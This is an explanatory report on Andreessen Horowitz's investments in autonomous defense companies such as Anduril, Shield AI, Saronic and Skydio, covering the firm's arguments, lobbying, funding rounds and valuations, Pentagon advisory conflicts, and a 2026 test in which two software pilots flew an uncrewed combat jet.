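# Andreessen Horowitz's investments in autonomous defense companies: Anduril, Shield AI, Saronic, Skydio and others

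## The firm and its argument for funding military autonomy

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Californian venture capital firm founded in 2009 by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had worked together in the 1990s at Netscape, the maker of an early popular web browser. Since the mid-2010s, the firm has also invested in companies that build uncrewed military aircraft and boats. Four of these companies matter most. Anduril, founded in 2017, sells sensor towers, drones and larger uncrewed craft, along with Lattice, the software that directs them. Shield AI began with a small drone that searches buildings and now also sells Hivemind, software that flies aircraft without a human pilot. Saronic, in Austin, builds uncrewed boats for the US Navy. Skydio makes small camera drones that steer themselves around obstacles. Soldiers and police officers use them for scouting.

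A venture capital firm collects money from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments and buys shares in young private companies. Most of those companies return little, so the firm needs a few to grow enormously and make up for the rest. Companies sell new shares in batches called funding rounds. The lead investor sets a round's terms and usually buys the largest part, and other investors then join. Investors make their money when they sell their shares, typically after a stock-market listing or a takeover. Until then, the value of their stake depends on what the next buyer expects the company to earn, which for a weapons maker depends largely on what the Pentagon will order. So a16z has a direct financial interest in how the US government buys arms, and that interest bears on how much weight to give anything it writes on the subject. The firm also warns, in small print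 under its posts, that it has not independently verified what its portfolio companies tell it.

"Uncrewed" and "autonomous" mean different things. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that the US flew over Iraq and Afghanistan, is uncrewed, but pilots steer it from the ground, and a16z says it takes more than 180 people to keep one running. An autonomous machine does some of the work itself. For example, a soldier tells a drone to search a house, and the drone finds its own way through the rooms. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Many autonomous machines carry no weapon, or carry one that only a person can fire. Funding autonomy therefore doesn't always mean funding autonomous weapons, but the distinction isn't firm, because turning an autonomous machine into an autonomous weapon is partly a matter of software.

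### How the practice came about

The firm invested in this field for years before it had a name for it. It had already backed Skydio and Shield AI when it joined Anduril's second major round in 2019. In *David Ulevitch, Katherine Boyle, Ben & Marc*, a conversation a16z published in late 2025, Horowitz recalls that he and Andreessen thought American business and defense had drifted dangerously far apart but "didn't have a plan". Both men had sold software to the Pentagon while at Netscape and held top secret clearances. For Horowitz, the turning point was Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google abandoned the project in 2018 after its employees revolted.

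Katherine Boyle brought the plan to the firm when partner David Ulevitch recruited her in 2021, and she named it American Dynamism. Ulevitch and Boyle (2022) announced the practice in January 2022 in *Investing in American Dynamism*. They defined it as investment in companies that "support the national interest" and listed aerospace, defense, education, housing, transportation, public safety, supply chains and manufacturing. This definition is broad enough to include almost any company that builds physical things in America. The post lists Anduril, Shield AI and Skydio as existing holdings, while Saronic joined the portfolio after the practice began.

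Ulevitch still leads it, according to The Full Ratchet's 2026 podcast interview *American Dynamism, the Future of U.S. Industrials*. Erin Price-Wright leads many of the manufacturing investments with him, and Connor Love joined as a general partner in July 2026. The portfolio includes weapons makers as well as companies such as Flock Safety, which sells cameras to police forces, and Radiant, which is developing small nuclear reactors.

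### Software companies as arms makers

The firm has made several claims for military autonomy at different times, and some are stronger than others. The oldest is that military strength now depends on software companies. Andreessen (2019) argued in *Anduril* that software was spreading technical know-how so quickly that other countries were putting new technology into their armed forces, sometimes faster than the United States. He thought the remedy was a new generation of defense suppliers modeled on Silicon Valley. Horowitz has said more bluntly that the companies he was investing in and the companies selling missiles and aircraft carriers to the country "weren't of the same caliber".

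*American Dynamism Summit 2026* (2026), published by a16z, supports this argument with two sets of figures. The first is a ranking in which the US once led in 60 of 64 critical technologies and now leads in 7, with China ahead in the other 57. These figures match a count of highly cited research papers by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The count measures science and is weak evidence of which army has the better equipment. The second set covers how long companies took to reach their first $100 million program. The firm writes that established contractors once took nearly 30 years, the first wave of startups took 15, and today's startups take under 5. Anduril won its first "program of record", a program with its own line in the defense budget, in three years. But a16z does not list the companies behind these averages, and while a fast contract shows that the Pentagon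 is buying more quickly, it does not show whether the product is any good.

The firm's own partners have moved away from the pure software argument. In the late-2025 conversation, Ulevitch says that Anduril needs motors, that the motors come from China, and that making them in the US requires minerals and mining. Boyle concedes in the same discussion that the US cannot build cheap drones as quickly or in such numbers as China can. Both points are persuasive, and they suggest that factories and materials are now a tighter limit than software. A lead in software would still help, but in his 2019 post Andreessen gives little hint that a shortage of parts such as magnets might hold up a company with excellent software.

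### Who pays for the research

Andreessen's second argument was that Anduril's approach saves the government money. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the contractor's costs plus an agreed profit, so taxpayers carry the risk that the research fails or runs over budget. He wrote that Anduril instead takes on "all the research and development (R&D) risk" and sells a finished product.

Private funding does shift risk away from taxpayers, who lose nothing if a company spends its investors' money on a drone that does not work. But if the drone works, the government may still pay more than it would have under a cost-plus contract. Suppose a drone costs $200 million to develop and $500,000 apiece to build. Under a cost-plus contract with a 10 percent fee, the government pays $220 million for development and then, leaving aside any profit on production, buys each drone at cost. A company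 that paid for the development itself might charge $800,000 a drone. If the government buys 300 of them, it pays $90 million above production cost and saves $130 million compared with the cost-plus contract. If it buys 1,000, it pays $300 million above production cost, which is $80 million more than under the cost-plus contract. Whether private funding lowers the government's bill therefore depends on the price and the size of the order.

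The margins may also be high because venture investors need profits from their successful companies to cover losses on the others. Competition could hold prices down, as could a buyer that knows what the products cost. No public audit appears to compare what Anduril or its peers spent on research with what they later earned back on sales, so the saving that Andreessen stated as fact is still unproven.

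He also oversimplified the old system. Traditional contractors do sometimes carry the risk. Boeing, for example, lost billions of dollars on a refueling tanker it had agreed to develop at a fixed price. Contractors also fund some of their own research, then recover part of the cost through the overhead they charge on government work.

Dan Berkenstock and Maggie Gray offer the most useful outside view in the Hoover Institution's *Venture Capital and National Security* (November 2026). They regard venture-backed startups as a strategic reserve, a privately financed stock of companies that can design, test and field new systems at commercial speed. This is an endorsement, though Berkenstock has ties to the industry, having co-founded a venture-backed satellite company. On cost, they are more careful than Andreessen. They write that investors carry "much of the early cost and risk", which leaves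 room for the government to pay later.

### Whether cheap mass deters

The third claim is that many cheap uncrewed machines deter an enemy better than a few expensive crewed ones. It goes back to the founding of Anduril. In a16z's *How AI Is Changing Warfare*, Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, describes the company's basic idea as putting more cheap autonomous systems on the battlefield. The fullest recent version is in a16z's *Investing in Ulysses*, a 2026 post about a maker of small underwater vehicles that started out in commercial work such as planting seagrass. According to the post, a Virginia-class submarine costs several billion dollars, takes years to build and puts more than 130 people at risk on every mission, so security under the sea "cannot rest on undersea assets too precious to deploy". The Pentagon calls systems that are cheap enough to lose "attritable".

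Some of the comparisons behind this argument are weaker than they look. A small underwater vehicle can inspect a cable, but it cannot do most of what a nuclear submarine does, and a16z says only that the Ulysses vehicle "aims to" outperform its rivals. In an earlier article, a16z compared the B-21 bomber, at about $700 million each, with the B-24 of the Second World War and found a 140-fold rise in cost after inflation. Comparing the price of single aircraft makes the old fleet look like better value than it was, because air forces in the 1940s sent hundreds of bombers against a target that one modern aircraft can hit with a guided bomb.

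Events give much stronger support to the firm's argument about the costs of attack and defense. Boyle points to Ukraine, where a thousand-dollar drone can destroy equipment worth far more. In the 2026 war with Iran, according to Reason's *America spent a fortune shooting down cheap drones* (2026), the US burned through costly interceptors while its enemies could build drones faster.

But deterrence means that the enemy decides not to attack, and cheap drones have a poor record of achieving that. Iran had one of the world's best-known arsenals of cheap attack drones, and the US and Israel went to war with it anyway. Ukraine built most of its drone force after Russia had invaded, so its experience is evidence about fighting rather than deterrence. China has not invaded Taiwan, the case a16z cares about most, but it had not invaded before the drones either. Large numbers of cheap weapons may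 still deter, since successful deterrence leaves little trace, but the firm is extrapolating from how well they fight.

Even American plans for Taiwan use drones and uncrewed boats to support the big ships, not replace them. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, has described a plan called "Hellscape" to fill the Taiwan Strait with thousands of them, buying time until US and allied forces can respond. Those forces still need carriers, submarines and long-range missiles. Eyck Freymann and Harry Halem argue similarly, in an essay on a16z's own website, that deterrence is a system that also requires long-range strike, secure communications, well-supplied bases and allied industry. The losses in Iran did not persuade the Pentagon to rely only on cheap weapons either. In September 2026, *US military must focus on ‘right mix’ of weapons amid stockpile concerns* (Barrett,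 2026) reported an official's call for a mix.

### The 2027 deadline

In *Investing in Saronic*, Boyle (2024) cited a Washington Post column for the claim that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had called on his armed forces to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027 or sooner. She based a startup's production schedule on that date, arguing that 2027 was "the latest we must be ready" because Xi had set the timeline.

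William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that Xi had told the army to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade in that year or any other. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military likewise treated the end of 2027 as the date by which China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan. Boyle's post keeps reasonably close to these accounts. A year later, Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin (2025) wrote in *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform* that China "is preparing to invade Taiwan as early as 2027", which turns a date for readiness into something close to a date for war.

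A planner may still reasonably treat an enemy's readiness date as a deadline, because nobody can be sure of an enemy's intentions. If the firm takes the date literally, the boats and drones that matter are those crews can use by next year, and most new shipyards and factories will come too late. Its recent texts use a longer timeline. When it welcomed Connor Love in July 2026, a16z wrote that "the next decade" will decide whether America can build fast enough. A decade is a more plausible period for building an industry, and it is also closer to the life of a venture fund.

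### What the firm wants from Congress

The same 2025 article launched a campaign to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. Its authors blame "Soviet-style central planning" and more than 5,000 pages of regulations for late and overpriced equipment, and they make five demands:

- The Pentagon should buy commercial products where it can.
- It should manage related programs as one portfolio, so that money can move to whatever works.
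- It should stop treating earlier government contracts as the main proof of competence.
- More companies should count as "non-traditional" contractors, a status that spares them much of the paperwork.
- Procurement officers should have incentives to take risks.

The third demand addresses a real circular problem, since a new company could not win defense work without a record of defense work. Congress accepted much of the firm's program in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. By a16z's own account in *Defense Acquisition Reform*, the act allowed portfolio buying and let commercial sales count as past performance. It did not require commercial items to be bought through commercial procedures, and it did not widen the non-traditional category as much as a16z wanted. The firm wants both changes in the act for 2027.

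The second unfinished item concerns who pays for research. A company can lose its non-traditional status by performing a single contract under the full Cost Accounting Standards, the rules that govern how contractors record and report their costs. The firm would prefer that the status depend on whether a company relies on the government to reimburse its research. Startups that spend their own money on research would then escape the heavier audits. This is a fair complaint for a small company, because compliance can cost more than its whole budget. It is less clearly fair for a company as large as Anduril. The Pentagon is often the only buyer of such products, so it has no market price to compare, and cost records are one of the few ways it could find out whether it is in fact paying for the research.

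The Soviet comparison is also questionable. In the late-2025 conversation, Andreessen asks Boyle whether the Defense Department runs on five-year plans, and she answers that it depends on the program. Horowitz jokes that investors should bet against any company that has such a plan. Yet the firm also tells Congress that the greatest catalyst of private investment is "a durable demand signal", meaning a government commitment to buy for years ahead. The two positions are just about compatible if the government promises to buy whatever meets a need and leaves the design to the market. Somebody in Washington would still have to predict, years in advance, what the military will need.

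Since the Iran war the campaign has centered on ammunition. In September 2026 the firm's site published Alex Oliver's article *Magazine Depth Affordability Is a Choice*, which takes its title from the term for the number of munitions a force has in stock. On its page for the practice, a16z argues that the country can afford the munitions it needs if it makes different buying decisions this year. Few people dispute the shortage, and Keating (2026), in *Under the Gun*, asks how the most expensive military in history can lack the ammunition to fight a war. But there is disagreement about how to fix it. The title of an article by the defense budget analyst Todd Harrison, *We can buy more weapons. We can’t buy more time* (2026), amounts to a rebuttal, and in it he urges Congress to keep America's "window of vulnerability" from growing. Cheaper designs would help more with drones than with the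 THAAD interceptor, which has to hit a ballistic missile in flight. By a16z's count the US used about a quarter of its THAAD stock in twelve days in 2025. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, warns Congress in *Rebuilding Munitions Stockpiles Shouldn’t Break the Bank* against using the shortage as an excuse for a soaring defense budget.

### Influence and the arms race

The firm lobbies openly. It describes itself as a bridge between Silicon Valley and Washington and promises to connect "capital, policy, and procurement". Boyle and Tim Sheehy, a sitting senator, wrote an article saying that the Pentagon favors entrenched contractors over startups. Contractors have always lobbied, and the older ones do it on a larger scale. In *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*, Stanciuc (2026) is troubled that Andreessen now advises the Pentagon while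 his firm has billions at stake in decisions his board helps to shape, and that his financial disclosure is not public.

Ulevitch answers questions about power by deferring to elected government. In Semafor's *Tech CEOs need to leave their ‘God complex’ behind*, he says he does not want to be the person the military calls for permission to act. He trusts a system in which voters elect leaders and those leaders make laws. This is a strong reply to executives who want a veto over how soldiers use their products, but it does not address Stanciuc's complaint about the advice elected leaders hear before they decide what to buy.

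In 2015, before the practice existed, thousands of AI and robotics researchers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, signed an open letter warning that a global arms race would be virtually inevitable if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons. The firm responds on the practice's page that China is already building such weapons at scale, so America can either build them first or let Beijing set the rules of war. This is a serious argument, because if the premise is true, American restraint alone would not stop the race. But Chinese planners can make the same argument about Anduril, which is how the signatories expected a race to work.

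Penny, Oliver and Chen (2026), in *No Man Left Behind*, make a moral argument instead. They start from the costly rescue of American airmen whose F-15 went down over Iran and argue that the refusal to abandon soldiers shapes what American engineers build. Sending a machine in place of a person does follow from that value, but it also gives the side that owns the machines less to lose by going to war. Penny, Oliver and Chen come close to granting this when they write that the same belief shapes "when we choose to fight".

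## The funding record and what it leaves out

Most of what outsiders know about a16z's defense investments comes from announcements. A private company in the United States does not have to publish its accounts or name its shareholders, so a funding round usually becomes public when the company or one of its investors wants it to. The record is therefore biased toward good news. Companies announce when they sell shares at a higher price than in the previous round, but they often don't announce sales at a lower price, and investors often don't announce that they have sold their shares.

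At the prices of their latest rounds, the four main companies are together worth more than $100 billion, and Anduril accounts for over half of that. The table lists their main rounds up to early December 2026, with dashes for unconfirmed details.

| Company and round | Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Lead investor | a16z's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skydio, Series A | 2016 | $25 million | — | a16z, by its own account | Led |
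| Shield AI, Series A | 2017 | $10.5 million | — | a16z | Led, took a board seat |
| Anduril, Series B | 2019 | — | Over $1 billion | — | Joined |
| Anduril, Series C | July 2020 | $200 million | $1.9 billion | a16z, according to press reports | Led |
| Skydio, Series D | March 2021 | $170 million | Over $1 billion | a16z | Led |
| Skydio, Series E | February 2023 | $230 million | $2.2 billion | Linse Capital | Joined |
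| Saronic, Series B | July 2024 | $175 million | $1 billion | a16z | Led |
| Saronic, Series C | February 2025 | $600 million | $4 billion | Elad Gil | Did not lead |
| Anduril, Series G | June 2025 | $2.5 billion | $30.5 billion | Founders Fund | Did not lead |
| Saronic, Series D | 2026 | $1.75 billion | $9.25 billion | Another investor | Did not lead |
| Shield AI, Series G | March 2026 | — | Under $14.4 billion | Another investor | Did not lead |
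| Skydio, Series F | April 2026 | $110 million | $4.4 billion | — | — |
| Anduril, Series H | May 2026 | $5 billion | $61 billion | Thrive Capital and a16z | Co-led |
| Shield AI, financing for the Echodyne purchase | November 2026 | $2.5 billion, of which $1 billion is new funding at the stated valuation | $28.8 billion | — | — |
| Skydio, Series G and share purchases | November 2026 | About $1.2 billion, mostly for existing shares | $5.2 billion before the investment | Axon | Unknown whether it sold |

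### What a valuation measures

A company's valuation is the price of one share in the latest round multiplied by the number of shares. A post-money valuation includes the cash raised in that round, and a pre-money valuation excludes it. Anduril raised $5 billion at a valuation of $61 billion in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). If that is a post-money figure, the company was valued at $56 billion before the round, and the new money bought 5/61 of it, or about 8.2 percent. The $61 billion valuation applies the price investors paid for that stake to the whole company, including the roughly 92 percent they didn't buy.

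Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company sells for a disappointing sum. Employees mostly hold ordinary shares without that protection. A company's valuation nevertheless counts every share at the preferred price, so it tends to overstate what the older shares are worth.

A price that an existing owner helped to set is also weaker evidence of a company's value than one set by a new investor. When a16z co-led Anduril's Series H, and so helped to set its price, it had owned shares in the company for seven years. A higher price made its new shares more expensive but raised the reported value of its old ones. This is not unusual. Founders Fund, which had backed Anduril from the beginning, was in the same position when it led the Series G a year earlier. Both firms also invested large sums at the prices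 they had agreed on, though, and their own investors will lose money if those prices prove too high.

By that test, the later rounds at Saronic and Shield AI support a16z's early judgment better than its own Series H investment does. The firm led rounds when those companies were small, and other investors then paid much more. But all of these investors are betting on Pentagon orders, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

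### When a16z came in

a16z led an early round at each of Skydio, Shield AI and Saronic. Other investors led later rounds, though a16z also led Skydio's Series D. When it announced a new hardware fund in 2026, a16z wrote that it had led Skydio's Series A in 2016 and first invested in Anduril in 2019. Anduril was then two years old, and investors already valued it at more than $1 billion.

The lead in Anduril's 2020 Series C is less certain than the other entries. Press reports at the time named a16z, which would mean that the firm went from new investor to lead investor in less than a year. Other investors led the next several rounds, and a16z returned as co-lead of the Series H in 2026, when Anduril's valuation was about 32 times what it had been in 2020. The firm's profit on Anduril therefore depends heavily on how much it bought in 2019 and 2020 and how much in 2026. It bought the Series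 H shares at a $61 billion valuation, and they have had only a few months to gain value.

### What Saronic's Series B investors gained

A company's valuation can rise much faster than the value of an early investor's stake, because each round creates new shares and the old ones then make up a smaller part of the company. Saronic's rounds are a useful example of this dilution because the figures are simple.

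The Series B investors paid $175 million for a combined 17.5 percent of the company, which was worth $1 billion after the round. In the Series C, investors paid $600 million for 15 percent of the company, then worth $4 billion. That reduced each existing stake to 85 percent of its previous size, so the Series B group's stake fell to about 14.9 percent. In the Series D, investors paid $1.75 billion for 18.9 percent of the company, then worth $9.25 billion, which reduced the group's stake to about 12.1 percent.

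That 12.1 percent is worth about $1.12 billion, or 6.4 times what the group paid. The valuation rose 9.25 times over the same period. Dilution accounts for the entire difference, since 9.25 × 0.85 × 0.811 is about 6.4.

The calculation assumes that all three valuations are post-money, that nobody in the group sold shares or bought more, and that Saronic issued no new shares to employees. The last assumption is the least realistic, since startups routinely pay staff partly in shares. If Saronic issued enough to dilute everyone by another 5 percent around each of the two later rounds, the multiple would be about 5.8. If the $1 billion valuation in the Series B was pre-money, the group started with 14.9 percent and the multiple would be about 5.4.

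None of this is an estimate of a16z's own stake, because other investors bought part of the Series B it led, and a16z may have bought more shares later. The gain is also only on paper. Saronic is not publicly traded, and a holder who tried to sell $1 billion of its shares at once might have to accept a much lower price.

### Axon's purchase of Skydio shares

In November 2026, Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras and already owned part of Skydio, agreed to invest about $1.2 billion more in the company. The deal gave some of Skydio's investors the chance to cash in paper gains. *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition* (Page, 2026) reports that the two companies had considered a full takeover. They settled on a minority stake without voting rights, and Skydio keeps control of its defense business. Axon also becomes the only distributor of Skydio drones to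 police and other public safety agencies in the US and Canada.

Most of the $1.2 billion would go to existing Skydio shareholders rather than to the company. Hupp (2026) reports that Axon's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission covers a purchase of 25 million Series G preferred shares at $10.19617 each. That comes to $254.9 million, half in cash and half in Axon stock. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, says in its Skydio profile that this purchase closed on November 5. The rest of the money is for shares Axon plans to buy from existing holders, through a tender offer and other purchases. Axon expects those purchases to close by the end of March 2027 and to raise its stake from about 15 percent to 37 percent.

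At $10.20 a share, a pre-money valuation of $5.2 billion implies about 510 million shares, of which Axon's 15 percent is about 76 million. Axon adds 25 million new shares, and if it pays the same price for existing ones, the remaining $945 million buys about 93 million more. It would then own about 194 million of 535 million shares, or 36 percent, which is close to its own figure. So nearly four-fifths of the money appears to go to existing Skydio shareholders. Adam Bry, Skydio's chief executive, also said that most of the investment would let shareholders and employees cash out.

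Whether a16z is among the sellers is not public. It had reason to consider selling because its first Skydio shares are about ten years old, and venture funds usually aim to return their investors' money in about that time. It also had reason to wait, since Skydio's valuation doubled between February 2023 and April 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026) reported that the payment would be a mix of cash and Axon stock, on terms still to be settled. A seller might therefore exchange some of its Skydio stake for a stake in Axon, which sells the drones to police.

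In one respect, the deal is better evidence of Skydio's value than an ordinary funding round, because Axon is a listed company that must explain the purchase to its shareholders. But Axon is also buying distribution rights, so an investor that doesn't sell body cameras might have paid less.

### Shield AI and the Echodyne deal

On the same day, Shield AI announced a much larger jump in value. Its *Shield to acquire Echodyne in a transaction valued at $5.3 billion* (2026) describes a plan to buy Echodyne, which makes compact radars that detect and track drones, and to raise $2.5 billion at a valuation of $28.8 billion. Bishop and Cook (2026) explain in *Shield AI to buy Bill Gates-backed radar maker Echodyne in $5.3B deal* that only $1 billion of the $2.5 billion is new funding at that valuation. They also note that the valuation is more than double the March figure, which must therefore have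 been below $14.4 billion.

Part of the increase in Shield AI's valuation may come from Echodyne, because a valuation set alongside a takeover often includes the business being bought. If this one does, the rest of Shield AI is worth about $23.5 billion, which is at least 63 percent more than in March but less than double. Skydio's valuation rose 18 percent between April and November. Investors are evidently far more excited about software that pilots military aircraft than about small camera drones.

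It is unclear how much a16z has gained from this. The firm led Shield AI's first large round in 2017, listed the company as a holding when it launched American Dynamism in 2022, and joined another round in March 2025. It probably still owns shares, since investors seldom buy into a company they are about to leave, and a16z has announced no sale. But it could have sold some or all of its stake privately, and it has not said how many Shield AI shares it owns. Many later funding rounds would also have diluted its early stake.

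### Which fund pays

Published figures for the size of the American Dynamism fund differ. In January 2026, a16z announced that it had raised $1.176 billion for the practice, as part of about $15 billion in new funds. Another account gives a total of nearly $1.8 billion. Both figures are probably right, since adding the $600 million that the firm raised for American Dynamism in April 2024 brings the total to $1.776 billion.

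Neither figure measures a16z's spending on military autonomy. Some of the money goes to companies outside defense, and much of the firm's defense money comes from outside the American Dynamism practice. The firm first invested in Skydio, Shield AI and Anduril before the practice existed, and its growth fund, which buys into larger and older companies, led Skydio's Series D.

The growth fund is also the most likely source of the money for Anduril's Series H. If a16z supplied a fifth of that $5 billion, its $1 billion share would equal 85 percent of the new American Dynamism fund, and few venture firms would put that much of a fund into one company. The growth fund received $6.75 billion from the January fundraising, and George and Raghuram (2026) announced its expansion in August in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*.

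The Machine Age Fund, a $1.1 billion hardware fund that a16z announced in 2026, does not belong in these totals because defense is not among its stated purposes. The fund is for the equipment that AI runs on, including chips, data centers and robotics. In the announcement, which Ulevitch co-signed, a16z cites Skydio and Anduril to show that it has long invested in hardware. Some of the robotics money could go to companies that sell to armed forces.

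### The smaller holdings

a16z has also made several investments in this field that are small compared with its investment in Anduril. It has announced an investment in Ulysses, which makes small underwater vehicles. In 2025 it joined a $31 million Series A, led by Point72 Ventures, for CX2, a Californian startup that works on electronic warfare, including finding and jamming the radio signals that drones depend on. With CX2, a16z is backing equipment that could defeat drones as well as the drones themselves.

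People sometimes mention Epirus, which makes a microwave weapon that disables swarms of drones, together with a16z's companies, but there is no clear confirmation that a16z owns any of it. One source of confusion is the "American Dynamism 50", a list of companies that a16z published to draw attention to the field. The list includes companies in which a16z has no shares, so being listed is not evidence that a16z invested.

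### Stakes, returns and a seat at the Pentagon

Andreessen Horowitz does not publish what percentage it owns of Anduril, Shield AI, Saronic or Skydio, what it paid on average, or how much cash it has received from selling shares in any of them. As a registered investment adviser, it has to report the total assets of its funds to the SEC, but not what each fund paid for its stake in each company. If one of these companies went public in the US, it would have to name every holder of more than 5 percent. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether defense has been one of the firm's best investments.

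The size of those stakes became a public question in June 2026, when Andreessen joined the Defense Policy Board, a group of outsiders who advise the Pentagon's leaders on strategy and policy. The board does not award contracts, but its advice on which threats matter, or on how much to rely on uncrewed forces, can affect the value of Anduril and Saronic just as a contract can.

Andreessen is not the only member with such interests. Berger (2026), in *Andreessen, Anton, Masters Headline Conservative Defense Policy Board*, reported that the new appointees also include Michael Anton and Blake Masters. The article ran in a magazine whose publisher has two of its directors on the board. Cleveland-Stout (2026), in *Half the Members of Trump’s New Pentagon Policy Board*, counted half of the members as working in the military industry. He wrote for Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that generally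 favors a smaller American military role. In August, Raw Story's *'Here to raid the cupboards?'* (2026) reported that government ethics watchdogs objected to the appointments because members had direct financial stakes in the defense industry.

One argument for having such people on the board is that the Pentagon wants advice from people who understand new technology, and many of them have money in it. Federal law also bars advisers from working on particular matters that would affect their own finances, such as a dispute over one company's contract. But that rule usually doesn't cover broad policy, which is what this board discusses. No response to the watchdogs from Andreessen or the Pentagon has been widely reported.

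Public disclosure would help show how serious the conflict is, but members of boards like this generally file their financial reports confidentially, which explains the sealed report that troubled Stanciuc. Ethics officials at the Pentagon can read it and tell Andreessen when to recuse himself, but members of Congress who vote on the programs and rival companies that compete for them have no way to judge whether those officials made the right decisions.

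## How the machines work and what tests have shown

An autonomous vehicle senses its surroundings, works out its position, plans a route and moves, repeating this cycle many times a second. It also has to coordinate with other machines and report to a person. Engineers have worked for decades on these problems, which get much harder when an enemy is trying to interfere.

### From sensor to operator

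Sensing starts with cameras, radar or receivers that pick up other people's radio signals. Software finds objects in the data and links successive sightings of each one into a "track", a record of its position, course and speed. Radar measures distance directly, but its pulses reveal the user's position. Cameras avoid this but measure only direction, so a boat following a ship by camera has to compare bearings taken from different places. If two bearings taken 500 meters apart differ by 3 degrees, the ship is about 9.5 kilometers away. If that difference is off by up to half a degree, the true distance could be anything from 8.2 to 11.5 kilometers, and the ship may also have moved between the two readings.

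A vehicle normally finds its position from satellite signals, which are so faint that a modest transmitter can drown them out. Without them, it can use motion sensors to add up every acceleration and turn since its last known position. A constant error of a thousandth of a meter per second squared in measured acceleration puts the vehicle 1.8 meters off after one minute and about 180 meters off after ten, because the position error grows with the square of the time. Cameras can correct this by measuring how fixed points on the ground shift from one image to the next. This works well over a town but badly over open water, which has few fixed points.

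The software plans a route by scoring possible paths on length, fuel and danger and choosing the best one, and it starts again when something changes. Coordination is a similar calculation across several machines. If ten drones have to search ten areas, a central computer can assign each drone an area so that none has to fly too far for its battery. This requires a working radio link. If an enemy jams the link, each drone has to carry on with its last instructions or agree on a plan with whichever neighbors it can still reach.

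Reports to the operator often travel over the same links. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire cannot get it while the link is down, and much of the argument about human control begins with this problem.

### What each company's product does

Anduril's Lattice is used mainly for sensing and coordination. It takes in data from towers, radars and drones, merges sightings of the same object into one track, shows the result to an operator and sends out tasks. A version called Lattice for Mission Autonomy also flies aircraft, so it competes directly with Shield AI's Hivemind.

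Shield AI's Hivemind software handles navigation, route planning and maneuvers on the company's V-BAT, a surveillance drone that takes off and lands on its tail. Shield AI also sells Hivemind for other manufacturers' aircraft.

Skydio focuses on tracking a drone's position and avoiding obstacles. Its X10 drone has six navigation cameras. Nearby objects shift more between two viewpoints than distant ones, so the software can judge distances and build a three-dimensional map to steer by, a method that suits streets and buildings.

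Saronic makes boats and the software that runs them. According to a company release in Seapower Magazine's *Saronic’s Mirage USV Hits the Water* (2026), the lineup consists of the 24-foot Corsair, the 52-foot Mirage and the 180-foot Marauder. The Mirage can run by itself or under remote supervision through Echelon, Saronic's command software. MarineLink's *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program* (2026) gives the Marauder a range of up to 5,400 nautical miles and a payload of 150 metric tons. Nobody is aboard to unblock a filter or restart a pump on a voyage that long, so the engines need to be as dependable as the navigation.

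### Two software pilots in one flight

The most informative public test of these companies' software took place on February 24, 2026, and used Anduril's YFQ-44A, also called Fury. Under the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, the US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside its crewed fighters. The YFQ-44A is one of two designs in the program's first batch. The other, the YFQ-42A, comes from General Atomics, an established drone maker.

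Anduril, which ran the flight, says in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026) that the jet took off and flew itself to a set point, where Hivemind took control and performed a series of test tasks. Lattice then took over and repeated the same tasks before the jet landed. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programs, confirmed the switch at a conference, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

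The switch was possible because the Air Force splits the software in two. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable and within safe limits. Mission software, which one Air Force officer called "essentially the pilot in the seat", turns a human pilot's brief instruction into maneuvers. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, defines how the two exchange information. This lets the Air Force update the mission software often without proving again that the aircraft is safe to fly. It can also replace a software supplier without replacing its jets, so no company can charge what it likes for upgrades because it controls both the aircraft and the software.

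The flight was good evidence that this standard works. Anduril built both the aircraft and one of the two programs, which weakens the evidence, but the other program, Hivemind, came from a rival. RTX Collins, part of a large established contractor, had also flown its own software on the General Atomics jet earlier that month. The separation does not protect an aircraft from faults in the flight software itself, and an autopilot error brought down a YFQ-42A in April.

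Much less is known about how well either program flew. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) describes the tasks as "combat-representative", while Shield AI, in Joint Forces News' *Hivemind Completes First CCA Flight Test*, lists changes of plan during the mission and "initial operational behaviours". Both programs performed the same tasks, so their accuracy or number of mistakes could be compared, but neither company has released such figures. Fury also carried an air-to-air missile within two days of the software flight, but that is little evidence that the software would pick a good moment to fire one.

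The Air Force is now running a longer comparison. At the time of the flight, it was not considering Lattice for the first batch of aircraft. By June, according to Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026), Anduril, Shield AI and RTX Collins all had production contracts for mission software and were competing to supply the final version. The Air Force planned a first review after six months and a final choice by summer 2027. It will pay the full license fee only if the software meets the needs of the troops who use it. This is a better test than any single flight, provided the Air Force is willing to withhold the money. a16z has backed two of the three competitors, Anduril and Shield AI.

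### X-BAT is still on the ground

Shield AI's X-BAT, a jet-powered combat drone, has not yet flown. It will take off vertically from its tail, so it won't need a runway. In November 2026, Aviation Week's *Shield AI’s X-Bat Moves Toward First Flight* reported that the company planned a first flight before the end of the year.

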